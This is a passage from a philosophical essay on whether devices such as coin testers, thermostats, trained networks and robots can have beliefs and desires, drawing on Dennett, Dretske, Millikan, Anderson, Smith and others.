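Fred Dretske, another American philosopher, objected to any theory that makes belief depend on interpretation. In a passage that Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Robot Intentionality III* quotes, he argues that just as a recipe for candy can't list candy as an ingredient, a recipe for thought can't include somebody's interpretive stance, because interpreting is already thinking. Dennett could reply that a chess computer's moves would follow the same pattern if nobody were watching. That seems right, but then what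 matters is the pattern, not the onlooker, and we should want to know what in the machine or its history produces that pattern.

Dennett's best-known example came out of a discussion about error with Jerry Fodor and other philosophers. He suggested starting with something very simple, a vending machine that accepts a worthless metal disc. Fodor had defended the possibility of thinking robots against Searle, but he called this case irrelevant because he thought Searle was right about artefacts like that.

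The machine sells soft drinks in the United States. When a customer puts in a quarter, the coin tester enters a state that Dennett calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Q "means", roughly, that a genuine US quarter is here. Some worthless discs also put the tester into Q, and it sometimes rejects good quarters. Physics explains an accepted disc just as well as an accepted quarter, and nothing in the mechanism marks either as a mistake. According to Dennett and Haugeland, the tester detects quarters, rather than quarters-or-discs, only because its designers, owners and users want it to.

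Now somebody ships the tester to Panama and installs it in a drinks machine meant to take quarter-balboas. American mints struck the Panamanian quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 on the same stock as US quarters, so the tester can't distinguish the two. Its mechanism is unchanged, but accepting a quarter-balboa is now correct, and accepting a US quarter is as much an error as accepting a worthless disc.

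Dennett thought that what the tester's first acceptance of a quarter-balboa means depends on how the tester got to Panama. If the local drinks company picked it because it could detect quarter-balboas, then accepting the first one is correct. If it arrived by mistake, the first acceptance means nothing until somebody notices that the tester is useful. Nothing inside the tester would settle the matter, not even a built-in counter showing ten years of American quarters.

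Searle and Fodor could accept all this about vending machines, but Dennett said the same about people. Suppose a man called Jones wakes up on a planet with animals called schmorses, which look like horses but are a different species. He sees one through the window. Either he wrongly believes he is seeing a horse, or he rightly believes he is seeing one of the local animals. Fodor and Searle thought there must normally be a fact about which belief a person has, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thought that once we know Jones's history, habits and surroundings, there may be nothing left to discover.

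The coin tester shows that what is inside a thing need not settle what its states mean, but this is not unique to borrowed meaning. The philosopher Tyler Burge argued that what people believe also depends partly on their surroundings, and he didn't conclude that they borrow their beliefs from anyone. The tester's meaning looks borrowed because the relevant part of its surroundings is what its owners want. That would not be true of a device whose own interactions with the world had settled what its states were for.

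### A robot that guards a sleeper

Dennett's second story is about a much more capable device. In it, you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule will need power and protection for about four hundred years. You could build it a fixed shelter, but somebody might put a freeway there, so you build a giant robot to carry the capsule. Because you will be asleep, the robot must make its own plans, find its own energy and keep out of danger. If other people have had the same idea, it will also have to compete or form alliances with their robots. It will need to be able to track and report on its own states. Some of its projects may last a century, and another robot might persuade it to abandon you.

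If no artefact can have more than derived intentionality, then this robot only seems to plan and decide. Dennett replied that if the robot's origin makes its intentionality derived, ours is derived too. The biologist Richard Dawkins had described people and other organisms as "survival machines" for their genes. Natural selection produced us because our ancestors' bodies were good at preserving genes, much as you produced the robot to preserve you.

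Dennett acknowledged that this has an awkward consequence. Genes are only figuratively selfish, and it is hard to see how real aboutness could derive from a figure of speech. He answered that natural selection represents nothing but still favours features for some of their effects and not others. Hearts spread because they pump blood, not because they thump, so they are for pumping, although nobody intended this. Such a history can also settle what a brain state is for, and therefore when it has gone wrong. Dennett concluded that a shopping list in the head has no more intrinsic meaning than one on paper. He also accepted that where a state's function is unclear, there is no further fact about what it means, and that thinkers have no special authority over what their own thoughts mean.

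Many philosophers cannot accept this. Saul Kripke expressed the contrary intuition that whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on what its designer had in mind, whereas a person surely knows directly that by "plus" they mean plus. Dennett suspected that Searle's position also rested on introspection.

Fodor tried to explain error without relying on introspection or evolution. Suppose I see a cow and mistake it for a horse. The cow can cause me to think "horse" only because that thought is already connected with horses, but horses would cause it even if cows never did. On Fodor's account, this one-way dependence makes the thought about horses, so applying it to the cow is a mistake. Dennett reasonably asked how Fodor could tell that the thought was about horses, and not about horses and anything else that looks like one. Fodor's test does not require neurons, so if it did work, a suitable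 robot could presumably pass it.

A better objection to Dennett, from Jafarov, is that "derived" has two senses. Our intentionality may derive from our genes in the biological sense that evolution produced creatures with thoughts. A sentence's intentionality derives from us because we have given the sentence a meaning. Genes never gave anybody's thoughts a meaning, so it doesn't follow that our thoughts mean things only in the way sentences do.

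This seems right about people, but it also weakens the case against the robot. You gave the robot one task, to keep you alive until 2401. Suppose that in 2250 it meets a rival of a kind nobody in your century had imagined, and forms a state that tracks what the rival is doing. You didn't give that state a meaning, since you were asleep and had never heard of such a rival. If the state is about the rival, it doesn't get its meaning from you in the way a sentence gets its meaning from the people who use it.

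The robot story therefore shows that anyone who says a thing made to serve another's interests can't have intentional states of its own must either say the same about people or point to a relevant difference. Searle could point to consciousness, but his objection would then be that the robot isn't conscious, and it would no longer matter who built it or why. The story doesn't prove that the robot has any beliefs, because Dennett only stipulated how it would behave.

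### Dretske on learning

Dretske accepted Searle's verdict on the Chinese room and asked what a machine would need besides a program. He thought the simplest ingredient was easy to find. According to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, a compass from a hardware store would supply it. The needle indicates magnetic north whether or not anybody is looking.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives his definition of indication. An event of type *R* indicates a condition *C* if and only if *C* in fact holds and, given certain background conditions,

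P(*C* | *R*) = 1.

It follows that nothing can indicate what isn't so. If somebody holds a magnet next to the compass, the needle no longer indicates north. Beliefs can be false, though, so Dretske proposed that a state *represents* whatever it has the function of indicating. A state can have that function even when it fails to perform it, so it can represent something that isn't so.

The next problem is where the function comes from. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, a commentary on Dretske's work, contrasts a thermostat with a rat. The thermostat's metal strip has the function of indicating temperature because a designer gave it that function. The rat is in a cage where pressing a bar produces food only when a light is on. Some state in its brain indicates that the light is on, but at first this state has no connection to pressing the bar. Training connects the two *because* the state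 indicates the light, and pressing the bar when the light is on brings food. Dretske held that the state then acquires the function of indicating the light. On his view, a state that has such a function and helps to guide behaviour is a belief, or at least a "proto-belief", and no designer or user had to assign it a meaning.

Dretske had also claimed that people respond to the meaning of symbols, whereas computers respond only to the symbols. Beckermann, in *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen*, objects that the mere fact that a symbol has a meaning causes nothing, even in people. The rat example suggests a more modest role for meaning. The rat's brain state came to be connected with pressing because of what it indicates, even if only that connection now moves the paw. A machine's internal state could also come to be connected with the machine's behaviour because of what it indicates.

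It is hard to tell from the theory exactly what the rat believes. Stich points out that the rat's state also indicates that the experimenter has closed a switch, and that pressing the bar will produce food. He can't tell which of these the state has the function of indicating. In another of his examples, a dog learns to hide in the basement when its owner fumbles with the door lock, because the owner does that when he is drunk and likely to beat it. It is unclear whether the dog has learned to recognise a sound, a drunk man or an approaching beating.

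On Dretske's theory a state can be mistaken only after learning has given it a function, and Fodor questioned whether there is a clear point at which learning ends. Behaviour that needs no learning is also a problem for the theory. A newly hatched cuckoo tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest, and Dretske was prepared to say that no beliefs lie behind this, because he didn't think there were innate beliefs. Dennett replied that natural selection is also a process of trial and error, spread over the lifetime of a species. It is hard to see why selection can't give a state a function if learning can.

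### Millikan on selection

Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, defines a thing's function by its history and not by what it can do now. Roughly, a thing has a "proper function" if it meets either of these conditions:

- it is a copy of earlier things that did a certain job, and it exists partly because they did it;
- it comes from something that has that job itself, and that normally does the job by producing things of this kind.

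A heart meets the first condition. Under the second, even a new thing can have a function, which Millikan calls a derived proper function. She applies the definition to artefacts, words and customs as well as to organs. A defective can opener is still for opening cans, even if it can't open one. This is hard to explain with theories based only on what a thing can do now.

Millikan's definition implies that if scattered molecules came together by chance to form an exact double of you, its heart would not be for pumping blood, and when it scratched an itch, the scratching would have no purpose. Many people find this absurd. She replies that the double is like fool's gold, which has the usual signs of gold without being gold, and that nothing remotely as complex has ever formed in this way.

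Ruth Millikan got from function to content by considering how parts of a system cooperate. One part produces a representation and another, the "consumer", uses it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the content is the condition that had to hold for the consumer to do its job as its predecessors did when they succeeded. (Her account also covers representations that direct action.) A frog's visual system produces a signal when something small and dark moves past, and the frog shoots out its tongue. This fed the frog's ancestors only when the small dark thing was food. The signal therefore means that there is food at that place and time, and it is wrong if an experimenter has thrown a lead pellet.

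This helps with the rat, whose pressing succeeded because food came, so its state seems to be about the availability of food. But critics say the method makes content too detailed. Shooting out its tongue helped a frog little if the fly was infected or a crow was nearby, so perhaps the signal should mean "uninfected food and no crow". Millikan replied that the visual system doesn't have the function of producing signals that match anything so specific, because nothing reaching the frog's eyes carries that information. This is reasonable, but it makes content depend on how the signal is produced as well as on how the frog uses it.

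### Three devices

On Dretske's theory, an ordinary factory-set thermostat is much as Searle described it. The strip does indicate the temperature, but its designer gave it that function, so its meaning is borrowed. Millikan's theory gives the thermostat a stronger claim to meaning of its own. A thermostat is a copy of earlier ones that people went on making because they kept rooms warm. One part produces the strip's position and another uses it, and the heater comes on at the right times only if that position corresponds to the temperature. A badly bent strip could then be in error in much the same sense as the frog's signal. But its function still depends on people's plans, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theory of original intentionality would be circular if the functions at its base depended on other intentional states.

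Suppose a thermostat's sensor drifts with age, so every night the thermostat compares it with a second sensor and stores a correction. Dretske would probably still consider the thermostat's meaning borrowed, because the correction only helps the sensor do a job the designer gave it. By Millikan's definition, the correction has a function even if no engineer foresaw its value, because it inherits one from the routine that produced it.

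A more advanced model might also have a light sensor that at first controls nothing. It tries out connections and keeps the ones that hold the room closest to 20°C. By December it starts the boiler early on dark afternoons. The connection exists because fading light reliably came before a cold evening, not because an engineer decided that one should mean the other. This is very like what happened to the rat. Dretske seems to have been open to such cases. When Dennett asked him about the robot and the sleeper, he answered that an artefact could acquire original intentionality, but could not have it at the moment of its creation.

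Dretske might still have wanted this thermostat to be more versatile. Some bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them down towards oxygen-free mud, where they thrive. Dretske thought it was unclear whether the magnets' function was to indicate the mud or just magnetic north. At least for a time, he solved this by requiring that a creature be able to learn any number of new ways of detecting the same thing. A thermostat that can use only its light sensor might represent nothing more than dim light.

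A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. During training, software scores the network's outputs and repeatedly changes the weights in ways that should improve the score. Suppose that engineers train a network to recognise cows in photographs. Some internal state comes to make the answer "cow" more likely because this improved the score, and it improved the score because the state tended to occur when there was a cow. This is close to Dretske's account of the rat. It also avoids some of Fodor's objection, because training often has a definite end, when engineers stop adjusting the weights.

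It doesn't escape Stich's. If all the cows in the photographs were standing on grass, the state correlated with grass as reliably as with cows. Millikan's approach favours cows, because the cow, not the grass, made the answer "cow" right. But if people labelled the photographs, "something people would label a cow" fits the history equally well.

It is less clear whether training counts as selection, because it usually modifies one set of weights rather than choosing among many copies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proposal by Justin Garson that things can count as selected if they persist while others disappear, even if nothing copies them. This would cover some processes in the brain and perhaps some in training. Even if training isn't selection, Millikan's second condition may apply, because the network comes from a training procedure that has its own function. A network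 whose random weights happened to match the trained ones exactly would label photographs just as well, but its states, like those of the accidental double, would have no content.

### When people choose the goal

One objection is that the network's states do have borrowed meanings, like those of the coin tester, because people chose what the training was for. They wanted a cow detector, so they collected photographs of cows and wrote a scoring rule.

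However, the experimenter also chose what the rat would learn. He paired the light with food, but he could have used a buzzer instead. Nobody concludes that the rat's belief is really the experimenter's. So choosing what to teach a learner does not amount to assigning meanings to its states.

The rat's training worked because the rat wanted food, and it wanted food before it met the experimenter. The network had no such prior interest, and its scoring rule came from the engineers. This is a good reason to doubt that its goals are its own, so the objection has more force against machine desires than against machine beliefs. But the engineers didn't decide which internal state would go with which feature of the photographs, and they may have to do research to find out. They also can't change that link just by agreeing to, as they could change the meaning of the "20" on the dial. If they agreed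 tomorrow to use the word "cow" for sheep, the word on the screen would mean something else, but the internal state would still respond to whatever it responded to before.

The circularity problem remains, since the network has its history only because the engineers had intentions. But it mainly affects anyone who wants to use networks to explain how aboutness first arose. If history gives states their content, as Dretske and Millikan thought, a trained device can be a counterexample to the first premise, even though people set up the training.

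### Robby and Sally

Anderson (2012), in *Machine Intentionality, the Moral Status of Machines, and the Composition Problem*, argues that no theory of "functional intentionality" can succeed. On such theories, a system believes something if one of its states carries the right information and plays the role of a belief. Anderson imagines a robot, Robby, that meets every such condition but has no conscious experience.

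In a thought experiment set in 2050, John spends everything he has on building a robot, Robby, to dig up a rare medicinal compound, C1, on a distant planet. Robby has special sensors because conditions there would ruin ordinary ones. When he finds C1, he reports how many kilograms there are and how deep they lie, and asks whether to extract them. After several years the market for C1 collapses. Robby's C1 detector happens to work, with some adjustment, for a valuable solvent, C2, on a second planet with different conditions. John sends him there, but Robby still reports kilograms of C1 when there are pounds of C2 below.

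John solves this by fitting a three-dollar translation module between Robby's language centre and his voice box, and a second one behind the microphones to translate incoming speech back. Now when Robby's central system produces "I love mining C1", everyone else hears "I love mining C2", but Robby hears himself say "C1".

Which compound Robby wants depends on whether the modules are parts of him. If they are, he talks about C2, digs it up and presumably wants it. If they are gadgets that John has attached to him, he still wants C1 and is badly misinformed. Anderson sees no principled way to decide where Robby ends and the gadgets begin, and he calls this the composition problem. Until somebody solves it, Robby's beliefs and desires have no definite content.

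Anderson then tells the same story about a neighbour, Sally. A kidnapper takes her to an alien planet, where her senses malfunction in a way that makes her think she is at home growing flowers, her favourite activity. She is actually mining C2 for him. The kidnapper secretly implants two translation devices in her brain so that her words fit what she is doing. If the implants count as part of Sally, functional intentionality seems to imply that she now has a genuine desire to mine C2, and that the kidnapper has merely repaired a fault in her. Anderson thinks this refutes the theory, because if Sally learned the truth after fifty years and screamed that she had thought she was raising plants, she would mean plants by that word.

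Some philosophers hold that if something regularly causes people to use a word for long enough, the word's reference shifts to that thing. Anderson replies that any answer to how long this takes would be arbitrary, and that no amount of time would turn Sally's wish for flowers into a wish for C2. He concludes that whatever makes her matter morally also settles the content of her states, and he takes this to be her conscious experience. Robby has none, so on his view Robby's words mean only what John finds it convenient for them to mean.

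If Anderson is right, a machine must deserve moral concern before it can have beliefs, so people who ask first whether it has beliefs and then whether it deserves concern have the order wrong. He leaves open whether something other than consciousness could give a machine moral standing. He adds that even if he is wrong and Robby does have genuine desires, John would hardly let his family go homeless to avoid frustrating those desires, so in practice people would still treat Robby much like a thermostat.

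The argument works best against theories that consider only present behaviour and its causes. Dretske and Millikan can reply that Sally spent years learning about flowers before she was kidnapped. That history gave her states their functions, and they keep those functions even when a kidnapper finds a profitable use for her. His implants make her words fit her work, but that doesn't make them part of what she thinks. Robby's detector and goal came from John, who has since put both to a new use, as the drinks company did with the coin tester. Sally's states might therefore have definite content while Robby's don't, for reasons unconnected with consciousness. If so, a robot that had learned for itself what to look for would be more like Sally.

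Sally's fifty years on the planet are still awkward for any theory on which meanings can change with use. But it isn't clear that consciousness solves the problem either. Hilary Putnam imagined another planet with a liquid that looks and tastes exactly like water but is chemically different. People there would have the same experiences as we do while thinking about a different substance, so experience alone can't determine which substance a thought is about. Anderson's story gives a good reason to care what Sally meant by "plants", but it doesn't show that her capacity to suffer gave the word its meaning.

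## What gives a device's state its direction of fit

A theory of content might establish that a number stored in a thermostat is about the temperature of the room, but it would not explain what has gone wrong when the number is 20 and the room is at 15°C. The number might be a bad reading, or it might be the temperature that the heater is supposed to bring the room to and hasn't yet. The obvious way to tell which is to look at what the thermostat does with the number.

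### The sensor and the knob

Aaron Sloman analysed a thermostat as having one state set by the sensor and another set by the knob. The sensor's state changes as the room warms or cools, and Sloman called it belief-like. The knob's state stays fixed while the heater brings the room towards it, and he called it desire-like. These labels are provisional. They describe two roles in a control system, and accepting them doesn't require agreeing that a thermostat believes or wants anything.

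The desire-like part of a thermostat is the set point, not the heater. A heater on a clock timer also warms the room, but no temperature counts as the one at which its job is done. A thermostat with a broken boiler can't warm anything, yet its dial is still at 20°C and the cold room still fails to match it, rather as a desire can survive in a person who is unable to act on it. Whether a device senses or acts therefore doesn't determine whether its states are belief-like or desire-like, even though sensing sounds like believing and acting sounds like wanting.

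Imagine an electronic thermostat with a button for keeping the room at its present temperature. Pressing the button copies the latest reading into the memory slot for the set point, so the chip now stores the number 20 twice, in the same code. When somebody opens a window, the sensor overwrites the reading with 19, the set point stays at 20, and the heater soon comes on. One 20 was a reading and the other a set point only because of how the device used them, just as the shopper's list and the detective's differ only in their use.

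Staying the same is not enough to make a state desire-like, however. Suppose an engineer reversed the subtraction in the thermostat's program by mistake. The heater would then stay off when the room was below 20°C and come on when it was above. The stored 20 would still stay the same, but the device would drive the room's temperature away from it.

Sloman also noted that a thermostat cannot change its own goal, since someone has to turn the knob, and cannot detect its own error. If its strip is bent, it may heat the room to 24°C before switching off, and its internal state will then be the same as if the room were at the set temperature.

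Engineers can relax both limits fairly easily. The thermostat in the previous section that checked its sensor against a second one could correct some of its errors, though not if both sensors drifted together. Another thermostat might lower its own set point when electricity became expensive, but only by following a rule it could not change. People also have desires they never chose, so it is unclear how much this should count against a device. The inability to detect error seems more serious, because people can find out that their beliefs are false. But frogs probably cannot, and many philosophers accept that a frog's brain represents flies.

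### Whose mistake it is

Sloman's analysis describes what the two states do, whereas Anscombe and Searle explained direction of fit by whether the state or the world is at fault when they don't match. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, quote a short definition of this normative kind from the philosopher Mark Platts, who did not endorse it. On this definition, beliefs should change to fit the world, and the world, crudely, should change to fit our desires.

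A thermostat seems to meet this definition easily, since people correct its reading when it is wrong but expect the room to reach its set point. But this "should" might come from the thermostat itself or only from the people who use it.

The direction of fit of a thermostat's dial, at least, depends on how people use it. Someone can use an old-fashioned thermostat as a crude thermometer by slowly turning the dial up from its lowest setting, because the heater will click on at roughly the temperature of the room. If it clicks on at 20°C and the room is at 15°C, the dial is wrong. If a minute later she leaves the dial at 20°C so that the house will be warm when she gets back, the room has to change to match the dial. Only her use of the thermostat differs between the two cases.

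On theories like Millikan's, a standard can come from a device's history rather than from someone's purposes. If an eclipse darkened the window on a warm day, the thermostat that learned to start the boiler on dark afternoons could therefore make a mistake by a standard no engineer had set. But its owner chose the 20°C, so, as with the network that recognised cows, the standard for a bad reading is more the device's own than the standard for a cold room.

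Sobel and Copp think that normative definitions of direction of fit assume the difference they are meant to explain. To say that people ought to hold a belief only if it is true, but may hold a desire that is unsatisfied, is to assume that beliefs can be true and desires can't. They also argue that norms like these must rest on something that is not itself a norm. Murder is wrong because of facts about the killing. Similarly, if beliefs ought to match the world and desires need not, some prior difference between them must explain why.

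When the woman uses the dial as a thermometer, she moves it until it matches the room's temperature, and when she uses it as a thermostat, the heater changes the room's temperature until it matches the dial. The two uses therefore differ in what adjusts to what, as long as we include her in the system. The dial might look like a counterexample because the norm changes while the mechanism stays the same, but this difference in adjustment fits Sobel and Copp's view fairly well. Others, including Gregory (2012) in *Changing Direction on Direction of Fit*, still prefer a normative account.

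One such account, from the philosopher Nick Zangwill, would exclude thermostats. Zangwill proposed that a state with the content that *p* is a belief only if the perceptual experience that *p* would make the state rational, and a desire only if the state would by itself make it rational to intend to bring *p* about. A cold metal strip causes a thermostat's switch to close, but it makes closing the switch rational only if we already regard the thermostat as having reasons.

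### What gives way

Michael Smith tried to say what direction of fit amounts to without using "ought" at all. His definition, from 1994, is about how the two kinds of state tend to behave:

- A belief that *p* tends to disappear when its owner has a perception with the content that not-*p*.
- A desire that *p* tends to survive such a perception, and disposes its owner to make *p* true.

Let *p* be "the room is at 20°C". The set point fits Smith's definition of a desire that *p*, since it persists through a reading of 15°C and turns the heater on. The belief half of the definition is harder to apply because it involves two states, a belief and a perception that removes it. An old-fashioned thermostat has only the strip, which would have to be both. An electronic one might store the temperature and update it every minute, so that a sensor reading of 15°C replaces a stored 20°C. On Smith's definition,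 whether a thermostat has anything like a belief therefore depends on a small difference in engineering. This suggests that the definition does not pick out anything very deep, at least for very simple devices.

Sobel and Copp argue that this account does not work for people either. Their main objection is a dilemma about the perception. If I perceive that the road is wet, I already believe it is wet, so a definition of belief that mentions such perceptions is circular. Smith avoided this by writing of a perception "with the content that" the road is wet, which I could have while thinking it an illusion. But such a perception need not remove the belief that the road is dry. An experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot, dry road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry.

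They also give the example of Fred, who sees enormous black clouds and admits that it looks like rain, but is still sure that it won't rain. Another character, Jim, won't let any appearance shake his conviction that 2 + 2 = 4. By Smith's definition, neither conviction seems to count as a belief. Sue supports the 49ers, an American football team, but only until they start losing. Her desire for them to win disappears when, by Smith's definition, it should persist, but it still seems to be a desire while it lasts.

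The definition is still circular if it requires the owner to take the perception as evidence that not-*p*, because taking something as evidence is itself a belief. Sobel and Copp also consider letting any kind of state with the content that not-*p* do the driving out. That would wrongly count the desire to see Paris as a belief, because being content never to have seen Paris tends to drive it out. The philosopher Lloyd Humberstone was less worried about circularity, since he did not think that anyone was offering an analysis of belief. Sobel and Copp reply that Smith was, because he wanted to say what a desire is.

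These objections are much weaker when applied to a thermostat. The driver, Fred and Jim all keep their beliefs because they can discount an appearance, which a simple thermostat can't do. If the afternoon sun falls on its sensor, it will just store 28°C. Smith's definition therefore fits an electronic thermostat better than it fits an experienced driver. Circularity is also less of a problem, because an engineer can identify the incoming signal as a voltage on a wire without calling it a perception or a belief. She would still need a theory of content to explain why that voltage means 15°C.

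Sobel and Copp conclude that direction of fit may be only a metaphor. They do not reject the broader idea that beliefs and desires differ in what they do, but they expect the difference to involve many roles, including roles in inference. If they are right, Sloman's two states have only a small part of what makes something a belief or a desire.

### Intentions about attitudes, and causes

Humberstone's own account relies on people's intentions about their own attitudes. Suppose a woman has an attitude to the proposition that the door is shut. Roughly, the attitude is a belief if she intends not to have it when the door is not shut. It is a desire if she intends that, given that she has it, the door be shut.

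A thermostat fails this test because it has no intentions about its own reading or set point. The engineer who designed it does have the intentions the test requires. She intends the thermostat to read 20°C only if the room is at 20°C, and she intends the room to reach 20°C when someone sets the dial to 20. On Humberstone's account, the two directions of fit exist in her and not in the device, as Searle would have expected.

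One reason not to rely heavily on this result is that the test would probably also exclude dogs and babies, who want things without having views about their own wants. Another is that intentions themselves have a direction of fit. If that requires a further intention about the first, the regress is infinite. Otherwise, at least one kind of state gets its direction in some other way. Gregory argues that Humberstone's account also faces a problem similar to the standard one for Smith's.

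Kissine tries to explain the difference by causes. Definitions like Smith's describe how a subject reacts to a mismatch, but Kissine thinks we can't use such reactions to identify the kind of state unless we already know what would satisfy it. He proposes that a perceptual belief is satisfied only if its object is as it appears to the believer and this appearance caused the belief. An intention is satisfied only if it causes the action, as the slammed-door case showed, and he adds that it must do so through smaller steps of control that monitor the action's progress. He places no causal condition on the satisfaction of a desire.

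Suppose a thermostat's sensor has jammed at 20°C and the room happens to be at 20°C. The reading is correct, but only by luck, because the room's temperature did not cause it. Kissine distinguishes a belief's being true from its being satisfied, so he could say that the reading is true but not satisfied. The set point, by contrast, is satisfied even if sunshine warms the room to 20°C before the heater comes on. In this respect the set point is like a desire and unlike an intention, which corrects the idea that a controller intends whatever it is set to do.

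But lacking a causal condition isn't enough to make something a desire. If I suppose, for the sake of argument, that the room is at 20°C, my supposition doesn't require the temperature to have any particular cause either, and nobody would say that the room ought to change to fit it. Unlike the set point, my supposition has no tendency to turn on a heater. So something like the second half of Smith's definition seems necessary, even if his definition of belief fails.

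### The hen, the bee and the gap in the thermostat

Each state discussed so far has had one direction of fit. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that the most primitive representations have two, and names them after a two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

Her example is the call a hen uses to bring her chicks to food. The call is *directive*, in Millikan's term, because its function is to guide the chicks to come and eat. It is also *descriptive*, because it can guide them successfully only if there is food where the hen is calling. The call presumably makes the chicks run over directly, without their first forming a belief that there is food there, recalling that they want to eat, and concluding that they should go.

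Honeybees do something similar when they return to the hive and dance. The dance varies with the location of the nectar, and the other bees' flight varies with the dance, so the dance indicates both where the nectar is and where to go. There is evidence that a bee following the dance first marks the place on a sort of map in its head. If the bee uses the mark only to fly there, Millikan counts the mark as a pushmi-pullyu representation too. But she also reports that a bee ignores a dance that points to a place where the bee has previously found a large body of water. Some bees therefore seem able to check the descriptive side of a dance before they act on the directive side.

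Millikan insists that these states are not just a belief joined to a desire. An animal can use a pure description only by combining it with a goal, and a pure goal only by combining it with facts. Beliefs and desires are therefore useful only to an animal that can draw practical conclusions, and they probably evolved later than these states.

By Millikan's definitions, a thermostat's set point is directive and its reading is descriptive, if being copied by manufacturers gives them functions. But in an old-fashioned thermostat, the gap between the strip and the contact is both descriptive and directive. The gap closes when the room is colder than the dial setting, and this turns on the heater, so the same physical state means both "too cold" and "turn on the heater". McCarthy's three thermostat beliefs fit the gap better than they fit the sensor, because they depend on the dial as well as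 the temperature.

An electronic thermostat is not more advanced than a chick just because it keeps its reading and its set point apart. A better measure of sophistication, from Millikan, is whether a creature can store information it has no immediate use for, or represent goals it doesn't yet know how to achieve. A thermostat can do neither, and its reading has only one use.

She suggests that human intentions may also have both directions of fit. If my brain already represents what I am definitely going to do, making a second representation to plan around would be wasteful, so the same one might both direct my action and describe my future. She treats this as a hypothesis about brains, not as a truth about what the word "intention" means.

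An intention to buy butter is a harder case than the hen's call. The call has two contents, that there is food here and that the chicks should come, so each can be held to its own standard without conflict. The intention has only one content, that I will buy butter, which serves as both a description and a direction. If I come home with margarine, the description was false and should be revised to fit the facts, but the direction was right and my purchase should have fit it. It isn't obvious how one state can be both at fault and not at fault for the same mismatch. The best answer is probably that fault belongs to a use of the state. The intention was fine as a guide to my shopping but misled me when I relied on it to plan a cake.

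In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that if we combine Millikan's claim about simple representations with the core of theories that derive content from function, every representation must both describe and instruct. A person's belief that the door is open would then also be an instruction, and one of the main reasons for introducing a special class of states that do both would disappear. One could reply that the case for such states rested on the way hens and bees adapt their behaviour to their surroundings without inference, and not on a theory of content. The thermostat also gives us a reason to resist Artiga's conclusion. A reading of 15°C turns the heater on when the dial is at 20 and leaves it off when the dial is at 10, so the reading is not by itself an instruction.

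### A robot that shakes hands

A pushmi-pullyu state has two definite functions. For some other states, the extent to which the state changes to fit the world, or the world is changed to fit the state, is a matter of degree. One robot, built to shake hands, starts with an expectation of what a handshake will be like and revises it as it feels the other person's hand. A single parameter controls how much it revises. At a low setting, the expectation hardly changes and the handshake is firm and forceful, while at a high setting, the expectation is fully revised to match what the robot feels and the handshake is limp.

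A simple rule would produce this behaviour. Let *g* be the grip the robot expects, *f* the grip it feels, and *k* a number from 0 to 1. After each moment of contact, the robot replaces *g* with

*g* + *k*(*f* − *g*),

and then squeezes so as to reduce whatever difference is left. Suppose it expects 30 newtons and feels 10. If *k* is 0.1, its new expectation is 28, which leaves a large difference for the hand to make up. If *k* is 0.9, the new expectation is 12, and the hand has little to do. At 0 the expectation is simply a set point, and at 1 it is a second copy of the reading.

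At a setting of 0.5, there seems to be no answer to whether the expectation is belief-like or desire-like. This is a problem for anyone who thinks every contentful state must have one direction or the other, but less so for Smith, whose definition is about tendencies, which can be weak or strong. A normative account could still give a definite answer if the robot's makers had a view about what should happen when someone offers a limp hand, but the answer would then come from the makers.

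The direction of fit depends on more than *k*. Consider a thermostat that smooths out a noisy sensor by letting each new reading change its estimate of the temperature by only 2 per cent. The estimate changes slowly, like Fred's belief about the rain, but it is still an estimate, because no heater works to make the room match it. A low *k* makes the robot's expectation desire-like only because the robot's hand acts on whatever mismatch remains.

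The robot works on the same principle as predictive processing, an influential group of theories associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston and the philosopher Andy Clark. On these theories, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to keep its predictions close to that input. It can change the prediction, which is perception, or move the body so that the input changes, which is action. To raise an arm, roughly, the brain predicts the feeling of a raised arm, and the muscles then move the arm to match the prediction.

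Some supporters of predictive processing have concluded that the brain needs only predictions, and that we could do without beliefs and desires. Junker (2025), in *How We Think*, finds a dilemma between this version of the theory and one that reintroduces the distinction between beliefs and desires. The first version is simpler, but Junker argues that a complete account of agency needs beliefs and desires to have separate roles.

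The handshaking robot helps to show why. Suppose it meets a man with an injured hand and should remember to be gentle with him next time, without giving up firm handshakes in general. It needs both a record of how this man gripped and a standard for how handshakes should go. If it has only one stored expectation, it must either forget the man or lower the standard. Its designers could give it two expectations, one that it revises to fit the evidence and one that it moves its hand to fulfil, and call both predictions. But the robot would then still have one belief-like state and one desire-like state. Predictive processing may show that the two kinds of state use the same machinery, but it doesn't follow that they have the same direction of fit.

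### When the mechanism is explanation enough

Even if a device has states with both directions of fit, it may be pointless to mention them. We could explain everything a thermostat does by describing its strip, contact and heater. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Jonathan Bennett asked when talk of wanting and thinking explains anything that a description of the mechanism does not.

Bennett thought thermostats were at least better examples than vending machines. The philosopher Ned Block had described a machine that sells a Coke for a dime, or for a nickel if somebody has already put one nickel in. Block called its state after the first nickel a low-level analogue of wanting another. Bennett objected that this state never leads the machine to do something because it "thinks" that doing so will bring in a nickel. A thermostat does fit the basic pattern of doing what it "thinks" will bring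 about what it "wants". It "wants" the room to be warmer, "thinks" that closing the switch will achieve this, and closes the switch.

This thought is about what closing the switch would do, so it is different from Sloman's belief-like state, which is about the temperature. Nothing in the thermostat varies with whether the thought is true. If somebody disconnects the boiler, the thermostat will go on closing its switch to no effect.

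Bennett concluded that attributing thoughts and wants to a thermostat is instructive but false. Saying that its switch closes at 66°F and opens at 70°F covers all the same behaviour as saying that it tries to keep the room near 68°F, without mentioning a goal. He proposed a "unity condition", under which explaining a system's behaviour by its goals is legitimate only if the goal unites a range of behaviour that no single mechanical rule would unite.

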